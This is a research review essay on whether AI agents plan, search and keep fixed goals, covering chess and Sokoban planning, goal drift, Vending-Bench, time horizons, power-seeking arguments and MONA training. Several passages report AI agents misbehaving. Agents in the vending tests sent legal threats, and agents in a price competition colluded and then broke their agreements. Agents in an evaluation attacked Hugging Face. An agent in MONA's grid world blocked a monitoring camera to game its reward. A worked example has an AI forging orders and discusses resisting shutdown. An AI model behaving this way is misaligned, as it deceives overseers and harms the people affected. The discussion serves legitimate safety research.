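"Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network" tested Leela on 22,500 puzzles, selected from 900,000 because Leela solved them and a weaker network did not. These were the puzzles most likely to need look-ahead, and the paper doesn't claim that Leela looks ahead in every position. Many of the puzzles involved sacrifices, and the signs of look-ahead were weaker in those that didn't. The tests also followed a single line of play, so they didn't show that Leela compares alternatives, as a search must.

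Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, reports evidence that the chess network Leela considers several lines of play and can process positions up to seven moves ahead, though this varies greatly with the position. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats the tests of Jenner and colleagues on another set of puzzles and argues that Leela's learned preferences can override its look-ahead when it chooses a move.

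### Plans in a box-pushing puzzle

The best evidence of learned planning comes from Sokoban. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung et al., 2025) uses a version in which an agent pushes four boxes onto four targets on an eight-by-eight grid. One careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The general problem is PSPACE-complete, so no fast method is likely to solve every case.

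This agent has no built-in planner and learned from rewards alone. Unlike Leela's network, it can repeat its computation, and it does so three times before each move. Bush and colleagues trained probes on the agent's internal state to predict, for each square, whether the agent would later push a box off it and in which direction. These predictions formed routes from boxes to targets, which grew from both ends at once. When a route turned out to be blocked, the agent often replaced it with a longer one. Its plans became more accurate when the researchers made it wait five steps before moving.

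They then tried to change the plans, using levels with a short route and a long one. They altered the agent's activations so that it would plan to take the long route. Depending on the layer they altered, the agent walked the long way in 90 to 99 per cent of attempts and pushed a box the long way in 56 to 81 per cent. Random changes of similar size worked in 28 to 34 per cent of attempts for walking and 4 to 32 per cent for pushing. The agent also began to benefit from extra thinking time at about the point in training when these plans became readable.

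Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, partly worked out how a Sokoban network of this type plans. It has separate sets of activations for each push direction, and a high activation at a square means a box there will move in that direction. The network's connections extend each path forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and obstacles produce negative values.

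A network can therefore learn to plan even when its trainers reward only results. Hubinger and colleagues discussed this possibility in *Risks from Learned Optimization* before anyone had such detailed evidence. But the agent plans within one kind of puzzle, and Bush and colleagues leave open whether agents in general learn to plan.

### Planned rhymes

Language models write one *token*, a word or part of a word, at a time. If they chose each token without planning the rest of the sentence, rhyming would be hard. For *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic gave their model Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it could answer with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

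Researchers found a representation of "rabbit" in a language model's activations at the end of the first line of a rhyming couplet, before the model had written any of the second. When they suppressed that representation, the model ended the second line with other rhymes, such as "habit", much more often. It also changed the words leading up to the rhyme, as in "His hunger was a powerful habit". When they inserted a representation of "green", the model could end the line with that word, though it doesn't rhyme.

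*What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) points out that this evidence consists of a few examples from one model, which outsiders can't inspect. Anthropic also says its method reveals only part of what happens inside the model.

Maar and colleagues tested the idea more widely on 23 models that anyone can download. They averaged a model's activations over many lines ending in one sound, did the same for another sound, and added a multiple of the difference to its activations as it wrote. One model had followed a line about a bird's wing with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards words like "light", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

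They also asked the models to complete second lines that the models had written, without the first line or the final word. Every model supplied a word with the intended rhyme more often than chance, so the earlier words in the line must have been leading towards that rhyme. Maar and colleagues conclude that even models with a billion parameters plan in this way.

Two other papers from 2026 find less planning. Hanna and Ameisen count a model as planning only if it represents a later word and that representation both causes the model to write the word and shapes the text before it. They gave models sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the choice between "a" and "an" depends on the word "accountant". They studied the internal workings of five sizes of Qwen-3, and only the largest reliably chose "an". Suppressing its representation of the planned word made it less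 likely to choose "an". In rhyming couplets, the models often identified a rhyme early, but even the large ones seldom adapted the rest of the line to it.

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, tested whether models use the rhyme information that probes find at the line break. They replaced the activations there with those from a couplet with a different rhyme. In the largest Gemma-3 model, this made the model use the new rhyme in up to 63 per cent of attempts. It had almost no effect on the other models, including a Llama model more than twice as large, which relied on the last word of the first line instead. The 63 per cent figure comes from only five pairs of prompts, and the rate ranged from 40 to 90 per cent across those pairs.

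The choice of where to intervene may explain part of the disagreement. Maar and colleagues intervened at either the line break or the word before it, whichever worked better for each model. Changing the activations at the word before the break may only change which sound the second line has to rhyme with, much as editing the first line would. A model could respond to that change without having planned a particular ending. Effects on the second line's words before the rhyme are better evidence of a plan.

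These experiments show that a model can aim at a word several words ahead within a single piece of writing, typically about eight tokens away. Choosing an ending early also falls short of search, and the experiments don't show a model scoring several complete lines and taking the best.

### Three days on one problem

DragonGod's 2023 argument relied partly on the idea that a trained model has little computation for each decision. This is no longer true of *reasoning models*, which are language models that write out long working before they answer. Each pass through the network has a fixed length, but the model can write down an intermediate result and continue from it on the next pass. Millidge anticipated that search might happen across passes in this way, and regarded step-by-step answers as a very basic form of planning.

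Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, describes a test on open mathematics problems in *About FrontierMath* (2026). The test allows a model to write a million tokens per attempt, which takes about a million passes through the network. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports results from a harder test with looser limits, on 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all unsolved in August 2026. A model could work on each problem until it found a solution, spent $300 or reached 72 hours. It had to write its proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

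OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems. It disproved one conjecture in 15 hours for $218 and proved another in 16 hours for $247. Four other models solved none. With larger budgets and repeated attempts, Astra solved three more, but Epoch AI spent over $220,000 on all its attempts, or about $44,000 per problem solved. Astra solved one problem in all six attempts, for as little as $47. It made 172 attempts on the problems it never solved.

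A larger budget therefore does not guarantee a solution, but other attempts have since solved some of these problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) lists 17 of the 68 as solved by 29 October 2026, many of them in a single release of proofs from OpenAI.

These results weaken DragonGod's claim that the agent must leave most of its optimisation to training because it has to answer quickly. An agent with seventy-two hours has about 260,000 times as long as one with a second, and it can work out things that its training never covered. If Ines had to decide whether her hospital should open a second ward, she could reasonably let an AI system think about it all weekend.

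Extra time helps exhaustive search much less, because with ten options at each step, 260,000 times as much computation extends the search by only five steps. Astra couldn't have found its proofs by listing every possible argument, so it must have relied on a learned sense of which ones to try. A long search like this consists of many quick, learned responses, and Astra didn't run a new three-day search before writing each token.

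An agent also could not afford to treat every choice this way. If Ines spent $300 on each of her 960 waking minutes, she would spend $288,000 a day.

Mathematics also has the advantage that Lean can check whether a model's proof is correct, just as the rules of Go determine who has won. Most of life has no such checker. Ines can't verify an estimate of how many lives a forum post will save, and MuZero's results suggest that searching longer with unreliable estimates can make an agent's choices worse.

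The mathematician Thomas Bloom chose the 68 problems at Epoch's request, and each attempt ended when the model found a proof or ran out of time or money. The searches were very large, but each was local optimisation in DragonGod's sense. They show that an agent can spend days of computation on a task someone gave it, which is different from choosing all its tasks to serve one goal of its own.

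## Whether AI agents hold one objective over long runs

Three days of work on an assigned proof are only weak evidence that an AI agent has a fixed objective. To test whether Ines has a single goal, saving lives, we could check whether that goal explains what she does on holiday and at the chess club as well as on the ward. We could also see whether she keeps to it when her brother urges her to earn more in an insurance office, and whether she drops one of her habits when it starts to lead to deaths. Seeing her finish a double shift would be much weaker evidence, because her manager assigned the shift and it ended at ten.

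Researchers have begun to test whether language models keep a goal when pressed to abandon it, and whether they drop a habit once it stops serving the goal. In most of these experiments, the goal comes from the model's instructions. The experiments therefore measure how well an agent keeps an assigned goal, and provide little evidence about whether training gave it a goal of its own.

### Pressure on a simulated fund manager

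Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had four language models manage a simulated investment fund. The *system prompt*, an instruction that a model receives before anything else, set a goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies in the portfolio. The agent bought and sold shares one quarter at a time. The low-emission companies were not the profitable ones, so money spent on one goal could not be spent on the other.

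The agent also received emails from people with a stake in the fund who wanted more profit, and news that rivals were doing better. None of these messages told it to change its goal. Arike and colleagues measured *goal drift* by comparing each run with one that had no such pressure. If an agent put 80 per cent of its available money into the right shares without pressure and 60 per cent under pressure, its drift was 0.2 out of a maximum of 1.

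When the system prompt simply stated that the goal was profit and the messages argued for lower emissions, drift ranged from 0.51 to 0.93. When the goal was lower emissions and the messages argued for profit, it ranged from 0.25 to 0.37. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, the more capable models, drifted most from the profit goal. Drift fell sharply for every model when the prompt added that this was its "one and only goal". Some of the drift may therefore have come from models treating the emails as a legitimate reason to reinterpret a loosely worded instruction, as a human fund manager might.

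The messages worked best when they appealed to helpfulness, harmlessness or honesty, which developers train models to value. An email explaining how higher profits would help pension funds influenced the agents more than a blunt demand did. This looks like Quintin Pope's picture of an agent with several values, where the situation determines which one guides it.

In a harder test, the agent's final goal was to cut emissions, but it first had to pursue profit for up to 64 quarters, until the fund reached a target size. It then had to notice this, return to cutting emissions and sell its high-emission shares. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did this almost perfectly, even after more than 90,000 tokens of pursuing profit, and its purchases never drifted in 240 runs. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters.

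The agents were worse at selling old shares than at choosing new ones. When it was under no pressure, Claude 3.5 Haiku bought almost entirely the right shares, but it held on to more of the wrong ones as the profit phase grew longer. An agent like this changes what it buys without undoing its earlier purchases.

To find the cause of the drift, Arike and colleagues replaced the profit phase with filler text of the same length. Drift mostly fell, so distance from the original instruction wasn't the main problem. When they kept the incoming messages but replaced the agent's own replies with random strings, drift rose with the number of such replies. The agents seemed to be continuing whatever pattern they found in their past replies. Arike and colleagues call this evidence only suggestive, since most of the correlations were not statistically significant.

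If they are right, an agent can appear to pursue a goal merely because it repeats its earlier actions. For example, it may buy low-emission shares this quarter because it bought them last quarter, and continue despite emails about profit. Only a change of circumstances can distinguish that agent from one that would notice if its habit stopped serving the goal.

### Taking over from an agent that has drifted

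Newer models resist simple pressure much better. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) ran the fund simulation with GPT-5.1, GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. With an explicit prompt, none of them drifted beyond minor fluctuations over 30 quarters of pressure. GPT-4o mini, included for comparison, still drifted.

They next gave each model the record of a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted, and let it manage the fund for ten more quarters. The versions of Qwen3 and Gemini that answer without written reasoning generally drifted further. Reasoning models resisted drift better, but only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the goal in the system prompt. The same model sometimes recovered in one run but not in another.

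Menon and colleagues also repeated the test in which the goal changes partway. This time GPT-4o mini cut emissions for 32 quarters and stayed in charge for ten quarters after the goal had switched to profit, before the newer models took over. Most of the newer models only partly dropped the habits that no longer served the goal. They identified the right goal and put each quarter's new money into profitable shares, but they didn't sell the old environmental shares, although their instructions covered the whole budget. Only GPT-5.1 consistently corrected the entire portfolio within ten quarters.

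In another experiment, each model pursued profit for 15 quarters, after which the researchers silently rewrote its system prompt to demand lower emissions. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once, while Qwen3 and the version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning consistently kept pursuing profit. Menon and colleagues count this as a failure, since the agent should follow its current instructions. The models that kept pursuing profit look more like agents with a fixed goal, but they are still poor candidates, because Qwen3 also copied GPT-4o mini's drift away from profit. A tendency to continue the existing pattern explains both results, while a fixed goal of profit doesn't explain the drift.

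The models that switched might instead have the fixed goal of doing whatever the system prompt requires. That would be a simple objective that yields testable predictions, unlike objectives that any behaviour would satisfy. Menon and colleagues tested something close to this by giving models a system prompt that required profit, then a user message that required low emissions. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini obeyed the system prompt in every run, but the Gemini models usually obeyed the user, even though they had switched promptly when the prompt changed. A model's performance on this test poorly predicted how well it resisted drift elsewhere.

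In a second simulation, agents in an emergency department had instructions to see insured patients before sicker ones, but faced pressure to do the reverse. The effect of inheriting another agent's drift differed greatly between simulations, so we can't use a drift score from one setting to measure how firmly a model holds goals in general.

Researchers still treat drift as an open problem. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes drift as a temporary subgoal coming to dominate the overall goal. In a team of agents, for example, the agent that checks answers may reject any answer that isn't beyond doubt, so the team never finishes. The heads of Milwaukee's playgrounds had the same problem in the 1930s, when each judged the budget by his own department's aim.

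### Running a vending machine

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) uses a simulated business to test whether an agent can keep working towards one result through hundreds of small decisions. Each agent started with $500 and a vending machine that cost $2 a day to run. The agent had to find suppliers, order stock by email, set prices and collect the takings. It could see only the last 30,000 tokens of its history, but it could keep notes. Each model had five runs of up to 2,000 messages.

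Claude 3.5 Sonnet ended with an average of $2,218, while a person who played once, for five hours, ended with $844. But the model's worst run ended with $476 and no sales. Every model had runs that went wrong, usually from the same small mistake. The agent would try to stock the machine on the morning of the supplier's delivery date, although the goods arrived later that day. When this failed, the agent turned to something unrelated instead of trying again.

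In that worst run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet declared the business closed, tried to report the continuing $2 fee to the FBI as a crime, and replied to every reminder to continue that the business no longer existed. In one of its runs, Claude 3.5 Haiku accused a supplier of failing to deliver goods that had arrived, and sent daily legal threats with deadlines that shrank from thirty days to one second.

These agents may not have changed their goal. Someone who sincerely thought she had closed her business might well object to paying a daily fee for it. The agent first misunderstood its situation, then failed to correct the mistake, which it could have done by checking the inventory the next day. An agent can keep the same goal while losing track of the facts, and from outside this looks much like a change of goal.

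Forgetting doesn't explain the failures either. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's sales stopped, on average, 51 days after its 30,000-token memory filled up, and across the models, the date sales stopped was almost unrelated to the date the memory filled. When Backlund and Petersson varied the memory of GPT-4o mini, the agents with more memory did worse.

Those models date from 2024 and early 2025. The successor test runs for a simulated year and adds dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who want refunds. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, Andon Labs, which created the test, estimates that a strong human strategy would earn about $63,000, far more than the top models make.

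Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a competitive version in which Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran rival machines for a year. Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price to its rivals and soon sold below it, as one would expect of an agent that put profit ahead of keeping its agreements. The $11,182 isn't directly comparable with the $63,000, because competing machines share customers.

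A low balance wouldn't show that an agent had lost its goal, because it might pursue profit all year but negotiate badly. *AutoVend* (2026), which describes a newer test of this kind, notes that final results alone reveal little about why agents succeed or fail. A high balance is somewhat better evidence that an agent kept its goal, because one that repeatedly stopped pursuing profit would struggle to earn much. Even then, it shows only that the agent kept to an assigned goal in the one setting where it was observed.

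### Consistent and inconsistent errors

An agent that fails because it is pursuing the wrong goal should tend to fail in the same direction each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, used this idea to ask whether the failures of AI models look like the steady pursuit of something unintended or like muddle. They gave models the same question many times and split the error into two parts:

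$$\text{error}=\text{bias}^2+\text{variance}$$

*Bias* is how far the average answer is from the right one. *Variance* is how much the answers scatter around their own average.

Suppose the right dose of a drug is 10 milligrams. A model that always recommends 13 has an average error of 3, so its squared bias is 9 and its variance is 0. A model that recommends 7 half the time and 13 half the time is right on average, so its bias is 0 and its variance is 9. Both have a total error of 9, but only the first always errs in the same direction. A third model, which recommends 11 or 15 with equal chance, averages 13, so its squared bias is 9, its variance is 4 and its total error is 13.

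Hägele and colleagues call the share of error that comes from variance *error-incoherence*. It is 0 for the first model, 1 for the second and 4/13, or about 0.31, for the third. Suppose the third model improves and recommends 10 or 12. Its squared bias and variance are then both 1, so its total error has fallen from 13 to 2, but its error-incoherence has risen to 0.5. A model can thus become more "incoherent" while becoming much more accurate.

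The experiments tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and safety questions, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. Multiple-choice answers were scored with a version of the formula that works with probabilities, and programming answers by which automatic checks the code passed. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the larger the share of its error that came from variance. This held even between longer and shorter attempts at the same question.

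Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions but slightly less consistent errors on the hardest ones, though that second trend was noisy. Averaging several answers made errors more consistent, as expected. If we average four answers from the model that recommends 11 or 15, the variance falls from 4 to 1 and the bias doesn't change. An agent acting in the world can rarely do this, because actions such as sending an email usually can't be repeated and averaged.

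RobertM, a writer on LessWrong, argues in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* that this measure doesn't match what people ordinarily mean by incoherence. A model with tiny variance and even smaller bias would score close to 1, but it would rarely make mistakes and could still pursue a goal effectively. One of the researchers replied that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be a more precise name, and agreed that some of the writing had overstated what the results imply for alignment. The team has since revised its wording.

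The researcher still defended the main inference that if most of a model's error is variance, whatever wrong aims it pursues should differ from one attempt to the next, which is less dangerous than pursuing the same wrong aim every time. That seems right for the tasks Hägele and colleagues tested. But their method needs a known right answer, and they acknowledge that this limits what they can measure about open-ended goals or hidden objectives. If an agent behaved well in every test and pursued something else afterwards, the tests would show no error to split into bias and variance.

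The effect of long reasoning may also have a more mundane explanation. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that a short argument may support only one answer to a question, while longer arguments can plausibly reach several. Answers from long attempts would then vary more because of the question, whichever model was answering it.

Different faults can also produce the same amount of scatter. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* distinguishes an agent that loses track of its goal from one that never looks for the information it needs and one that has the wrong values. It proposes repeating the goal just before the agent makes its decision. If the agent then acts correctly, it still had the goal but had lost track of it. The post doesn't report any results, but this test would show more directly whether the goal stays fixed than a measure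 of scatter does, since Ines might give wildly different doses on five exhausting nights and want to save the patient on all of them.

### Training a network to imitate an optimiser

Hägele and colleagues also trained networks to copy an optimiser directly. The optimiser's task was to reach the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function,

$$f(x)=\tfrac12(x-b)^{\top}A(x-b)$$

where *b* is the lowest point and *A* sets the shape of the bowl, which curved 50 times as sharply in one direction as in another. A hand-written program moved downhill from random starting points in steps of fixed length. Networks of several sizes learned to predict its next step from its current position, with the numbers written out as digits, much as a language model predicts text. The researchers then let each network continue from its own predictions, so that an error at one step changed where the next one started.

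Variance made up a growing share of the networks' error as the steps went on. Bias and variance were both lower in larger networks, but bias fell faster with size. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the networks learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps.

RobertM objected that the smaller networks were aiming at the right point but weren't good enough to reach it, so their bias is no evidence about wrong goals. The researcher answered that trends in small systems often continue in much larger ones, and that such measurements are a better guide to future AI than thought experiments. That may be so, but it doesn't show that the smaller networks had a different aim.

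The networks also had to reproduce only the optimiser's steps, not the calculation that produced them. In Millidge's terms this is amortised optimisation, and a network could do well at it without comparing two possible steps. The experiment is therefore evidence about how long learned imitation can stand in for a simple calculation. It doesn't show how steadily an agent would pursue a goal if it could measure its own progress down the bowl.

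### What time horizons measure

AI agents can now complete much longer tasks than they could in 2024, but this does not necessarily mean they have become better at holding a goal. The best-known measure comes from METR, which evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50 per cent time horizon as the length of task at which it is expected to succeed half the time, where length is the time a human expert needs, not the time the model takes.

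Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains the calculation. Researchers time people on a set of tasks, run each model about eight times on each one, and fit a curve that relates the chance of success to the logarithm of the human time *t*:

$$P(\text{success})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\alpha-\beta\ln t)}}$$

The horizon is the task length *t* at which the predicted success rate is one half. A model that succeeds at 90 per cent of one-hour tasks and 50 per cent of four-hour tasks has a horizon of four hours, and the curve predicts that it will succeed at 10 per cent of sixteen-hour tasks.

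METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. It gave only a lower limit of 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, and it warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its present tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) had already noted that few of the tasks were still too hard for the latest models. As a result, the estimates increasingly depend on how the analysts fit the curve. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting one modelling mistake lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20 per cent.

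A model with a 12-hour horizon could have finished the work in forty minutes and received the same score, so the figure doesn't show that it kept a goal for 12 hours. It also doesn't show what the model would do without an assigned task, or whether it would still have the same objective long after finishing one.

However, long tasks do require some constancy of aim. One commenter on RobertM's post argued that solving a new problem through a long chain of steps requires every step to serve the same end, and that AI companies are deliberately training for this. Rising horizons are therefore good evidence that agents can now keep to a task's aim for longer. An agent may pursue such an aim very hard without having a goal beyond it. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that the OpenAI agents that attacked the AI company Hugging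 Face in July seemed mainly to want to understand how the scorer in their evaluation worked.

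## Whether AI risk depends on global optimisation

Many warnings about advanced AI begin with *instrumental convergence*, the claim that agents with very different final goals have reason to pursue the same few means. Money, computing power and staying switched on would help an AI make paperclips, cure diseases or win at Go. A capable enough AI might therefore take resources that people need and resist anyone who tried to stop it.

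These warnings could still apply even if no agent can choose every action by searching for what best serves its goal. An AI can plan a theft without calculating how to open each file. If the Ines who reviews her habits once a month decided during a review that she could save more lives by embezzling from the hospital and buying malaria nets, she could work out how to do it and still catch the tram out of habit. Finding a harmful plan is a single task, so a local optimiser can do it. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, for example, were working on an assigned evaluation.

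DragonGod's argument weakens risk scenarios in which the AI never makes a mistake. An AI that hid its intentions for years by calculating the effect of every word would be close to a global optimiser, and a bounded agent would probably make occasional mistakes. In other scenarios, the danger depends less on how often an AI searches than on its goals and whether anything restrains it.

### What a fixed goal adds

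nostalgebraist cares whether AIs will have a fixed-goal wrapper because an agent with one would be hard to align in ways that other agents might not be. An AI without a wrapper might be unsure about morality and open to persuasion, as nostalgebraist is. It could still replace humans as the dominant species, which nostalgebraist thinks would be bad, but far less bad than what an AI with a wrapper would do.

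One reason is that a nearly right goal may not be good enough. Suppose a hospital gives an AI the fixed goal of keeping as many patients as possible alive for a year, but doesn't mention pain. If some treatment saves one more patient in a thousand but leaves the other 999 in agony, the AI will choose it. Its designers would hate this result, even though they also want patients to live.

The goal also can't mature as the agent learns. nostalgebraist imagines a child who loves spaceships at eight, astronautical engineering at eighteen and theoretical physics at thirty. Each interest grows out of the one before, although the eight-year-old couldn't have understood the later ones. If an AI with a wrapper had the child's goal, it might learn far more than the physicist and see that its idea of a spaceship was naive, but it would keep pursuing that idea.

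A commenter described a design that avoids some of this, in which the AI tries to find out what people want and remains uncertain about it. Suppose it is 95 per cent sure that fetching a coffee is worth 1, but thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that it has misunderstood people so badly that the true value is −10^25, the commenter's figure for human extinction. The expected value is then

$$0.95\times 1-0.05\times 10^{25}\approx -5\times 10^{23}$$

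so the AI should leave the coffee alone and learn more first. Its deepest aim, to do what people want, could stay fixed while its idea of what they want improved. A fixed goal therefore need not prevent correction. But the designers would still have to specify what counts as evidence of what people want, and the AI might never let them correct a mistake in that.

Another commenter thought that an AI without a wrapper might eventually build an AI with one, because fixed-goal agents are the most efficient at achieving goals. If so, keeping wrappers out of the first advanced AIs would only postpone the problem.

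### Objectives and examples

In *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, Millidge argues that direct and amortised optimisers need different safeguards. With enough computing power, a direct optimiser can suddenly behave in ways that nothing in its past suggested. If its computing power is unlimited, designers can control only its objective, so they have to get that right. An amortised agent repeats and extends what worked in training, so the choice of training examples matters as well.

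Millidge thinks such agents are probably much safer. If the examples contain almost nothing dangerous, a model should become safer as it learns them more accurately. Learning from examples also limits what the model can do. If someone asks a language model for a textbook from 2100 on how to align AI, the training text contains no such book, so an ideal predictor would write what people today imagine the book would say, which may be wrong.

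Millidge adds that designers could overestimate the safety of an amortised agent if it had learned to search internally. Researchers have since found a network that learned to plan in Sokoban, and reasoning models can work on a problem for days. Learned habits still influence which ideas are tried, but a long search can combine those ideas into something absent from the training examples. Designers of systems that combine learned habits with search therefore have to worry about both the objective and the training examples.

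### Shifting aims and wide tasks

An AI whose goals change might still seek power. TekhneMakre, a pseudonymous commenter on nostalgebraist's question, argues that a mind whose goals keep changing would still seek most of the means that other agents find useful. The retired engineer, for example, never has one goal for long, but money and good eyesight help him with all his puzzles.

Protecting the current goal is an exception, since an agent that doesn't mind its goals changing has no reason to protect them. Frequent changes in goals also discourage slow investments. If the engineer cared only about this week's puzzle, he wouldn't save for next year's. So TekhneMakre's point is strongest for resources that an agent can acquire quickly and use for almost anything, such as money or computing power.

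TekhneMakre also explains why theorists so often discuss agents with fixed goals. People tend to assume that a cleverer AI would realise its goal was stupid. A fixed-goal agent is a useful counterexample, whether or not anyone will build one, because it could in principle be arbitrarily clever and still pursue a stupid goal.

The AI researcher Jessica Taylor argues that how much of the world an agent tries to control depends on its task. Proving a hard theorem may take a long time but affects little of the world. Exploring space requires trade-offs over a large part of the world, and Taylor expects an effective agent to handle them with something like a utility function over that part, though such an agent doesn't need a goal that covers its whole life.

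Suppose a health ministry tells an AI to vaccinate every child in the country against measles by the end of next year. The AI has no goal beyond that date. With the lorries it has, it expects a 75 per cent chance of success. It could forge some orders and divert lorries that are carrying food, which would raise the chance to 85 per cent if nobody noticed. If somebody did notice, the ministry would shut it down, and the chance would fall to 20 per cent. With a 30 per cent risk of discovery, forging the orders gives

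$$0.7\times 85+0.3\times 20=65.5\text{ per cent}$$

so the AI does better by staying honest. If it is a better forger and the risk is only 10 per cent, the chance of success is 78.5 per cent, and it has a reason to divert the lorries.

The task's deadline doesn't remove this reason, but it depends on several premises. The AI must consider plans that involve forgery and be able to carry them out. It must care more about succeeding at the task than about everything else, including the people waiting for the food. It must also prefer 78.5 per cent to 75, whereas a satisficer with an aspiration level of 70 per cent would already have stopped looking. None of these premises requires a wrapper or search at every step.

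### Thorstad's doubts about power-seeking

An agent might not do terrible things to get power, even if power would help it. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad distinguishes three claims that are easy to confuse: that power would help many agents achieve their goals, that many agents would pursue it, and that many would pursue it far enough to permanently disempower humanity. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare.

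Thorstad examines a theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues which shows, roughly, that most possible rewards favour keeping options open. In a simplified version, an AI must end up permanently in one of three states: switched off, working in room A or working in room B. Rewards of 1, 2 and 3 can be assigned to these states in six ways. Being switched off gets the highest reward in two of them, so in the other four the AI does best by avoiding shutdown.

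Thorstad objects that designers don't choose rewards at random. Similarly, a decent person is unlikely to harm an old lady, even though there are many more ways to harm her than to help her.

He also proposes replacing the off state with "Dreamland", a large set of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the AI can never leave. If Dreamland has ten states, there are twelve states in total, and one of the ten gets the highest reward in five-sixths of the possible reward orderings. By the same counting argument, most AIs would choose to count sheep for ever. If they would, designers have an easy way to make them harmless. If they wouldn't, because an intelligent agent would see that all the sheep-counting states are much alike, then counting states is also weak evidence about whether it would avoid shutdown.

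Another model, by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares, divides the universe into regions. An agent strips resources from a region it doesn't care about whenever it can use them elsewhere. It will even strip a region it does care about if the gain elsewhere is large enough. Thorstad replies that the model doesn't assign a low weight to the region where people live, and that the designers could assign it a high one.

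Setting a weight may not be enough in practice. Taylor points out that Alice wants good food in her own stomach, so an AI that is to serve her must translate her goal into one about someone else's stomach. The AI must also recognise the things she cares about, though it may sort the world into quite different categories. These difficulties don't show that designers will fail.

Thorstad's criticism threatens the premise in the vaccination example that success outweighs everything else. Whether that premise holds depends partly on the reach claim. If everything an AI does serves a single goal, only that goal can give it a reason to leave the food lorries alone. An AI with several values might leave them alone because it also cares about the people waiting for food. But having several values doesn't protect people if none of those values is concern for them, or if that concern is weak. Thorstad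 concludes only that current theorems don't strongly support the argument from power-seeking, and leaves open whether better theorems or less formal arguments could.

### Training an agent one step at a time

Developers could also try to limit how far ahead training teaches an AI to plan. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose *myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval*. In ordinary reinforcement learning, training favours the action *a* that maximises the reward now plus the expected rewards later:

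$$r(s_i,a_i)+\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j=i+1}^{T}\gamma^{\,j-i}\,r(s_j,a_j)\Big]$$

Here *s* is the situation at each step, *T* is the last step and γ is the discount factor. An action can score well because it prepares for a trick twenty steps later, even if nobody understands the trick. MONA drops the later rewards and adds an overseer's approval:

$$r^{I}(s_i,a_i)+r^{A}(s_i,a_i)$$

The first term is the immediate reward. The second is the overseer's estimate, made without seeing the outcome, of how much the action improves future prospects. An agent can still learn to carry out a long plan, provided each step looks sensible to the overseer. But it gains nothing in training from a step whose only benefit is a later reward the overseer didn't foresee.

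Farquhar and colleagues tested this in a small grid world. The agent should push one box into a hole, which earns 1 point, and it loses 0.01 for each step. A camera monitors the hole and ends the game when it detects a box going in. If the agent first blocks the camera with a box, it can put both boxes in the hole and score twice. If the honest route takes 5 steps and cheating takes 15, the honest route earns 0.95 and cheating earns 1.85, so ordinary training favours cheating. Under MONA, the approval for each move came from its value to an agent that doesn't cheat, and blocking the camera only wastes such an agent's time.

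*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports how often networks cheated in the data that Farquhar and colleagues released. Networks trained in the ordinary way cheated 91.5 per cent of the time and did what the designers intended 7.7 per cent of the time. Networks trained with MONA never cheated and behaved as intended 99.9 per cent of the time. The test favoured MONA because the overseer already knew how a well-behaved agent would value each move.

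Heath replaced that overseer with a learned one in a small trial. In the best version, the agent again showed no cheating, but it did the task as intended only 11.9 per cent of the time. It had trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, so it may not have learned the task yet.

MONA can make an agent less capable even when the overseer works well. In the second game of its 2016 match against Lee Sedol, AlphaGo played Move 37, which looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer who thought it was a blunder would not have approved it, so Farquhar and colleagues think MONA would struggle to teach such a move. They prove that an agent guided by an expert's estimates can do at least as well as the expert, and that perfect estimates would make it optimal. But MONA prevents the agent from learning strategies that nobody can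 recognise as good, along with harmful ones. For this reason they don't recommend MONA for today's systems, whose mistakes they think developers can still detect and correct.

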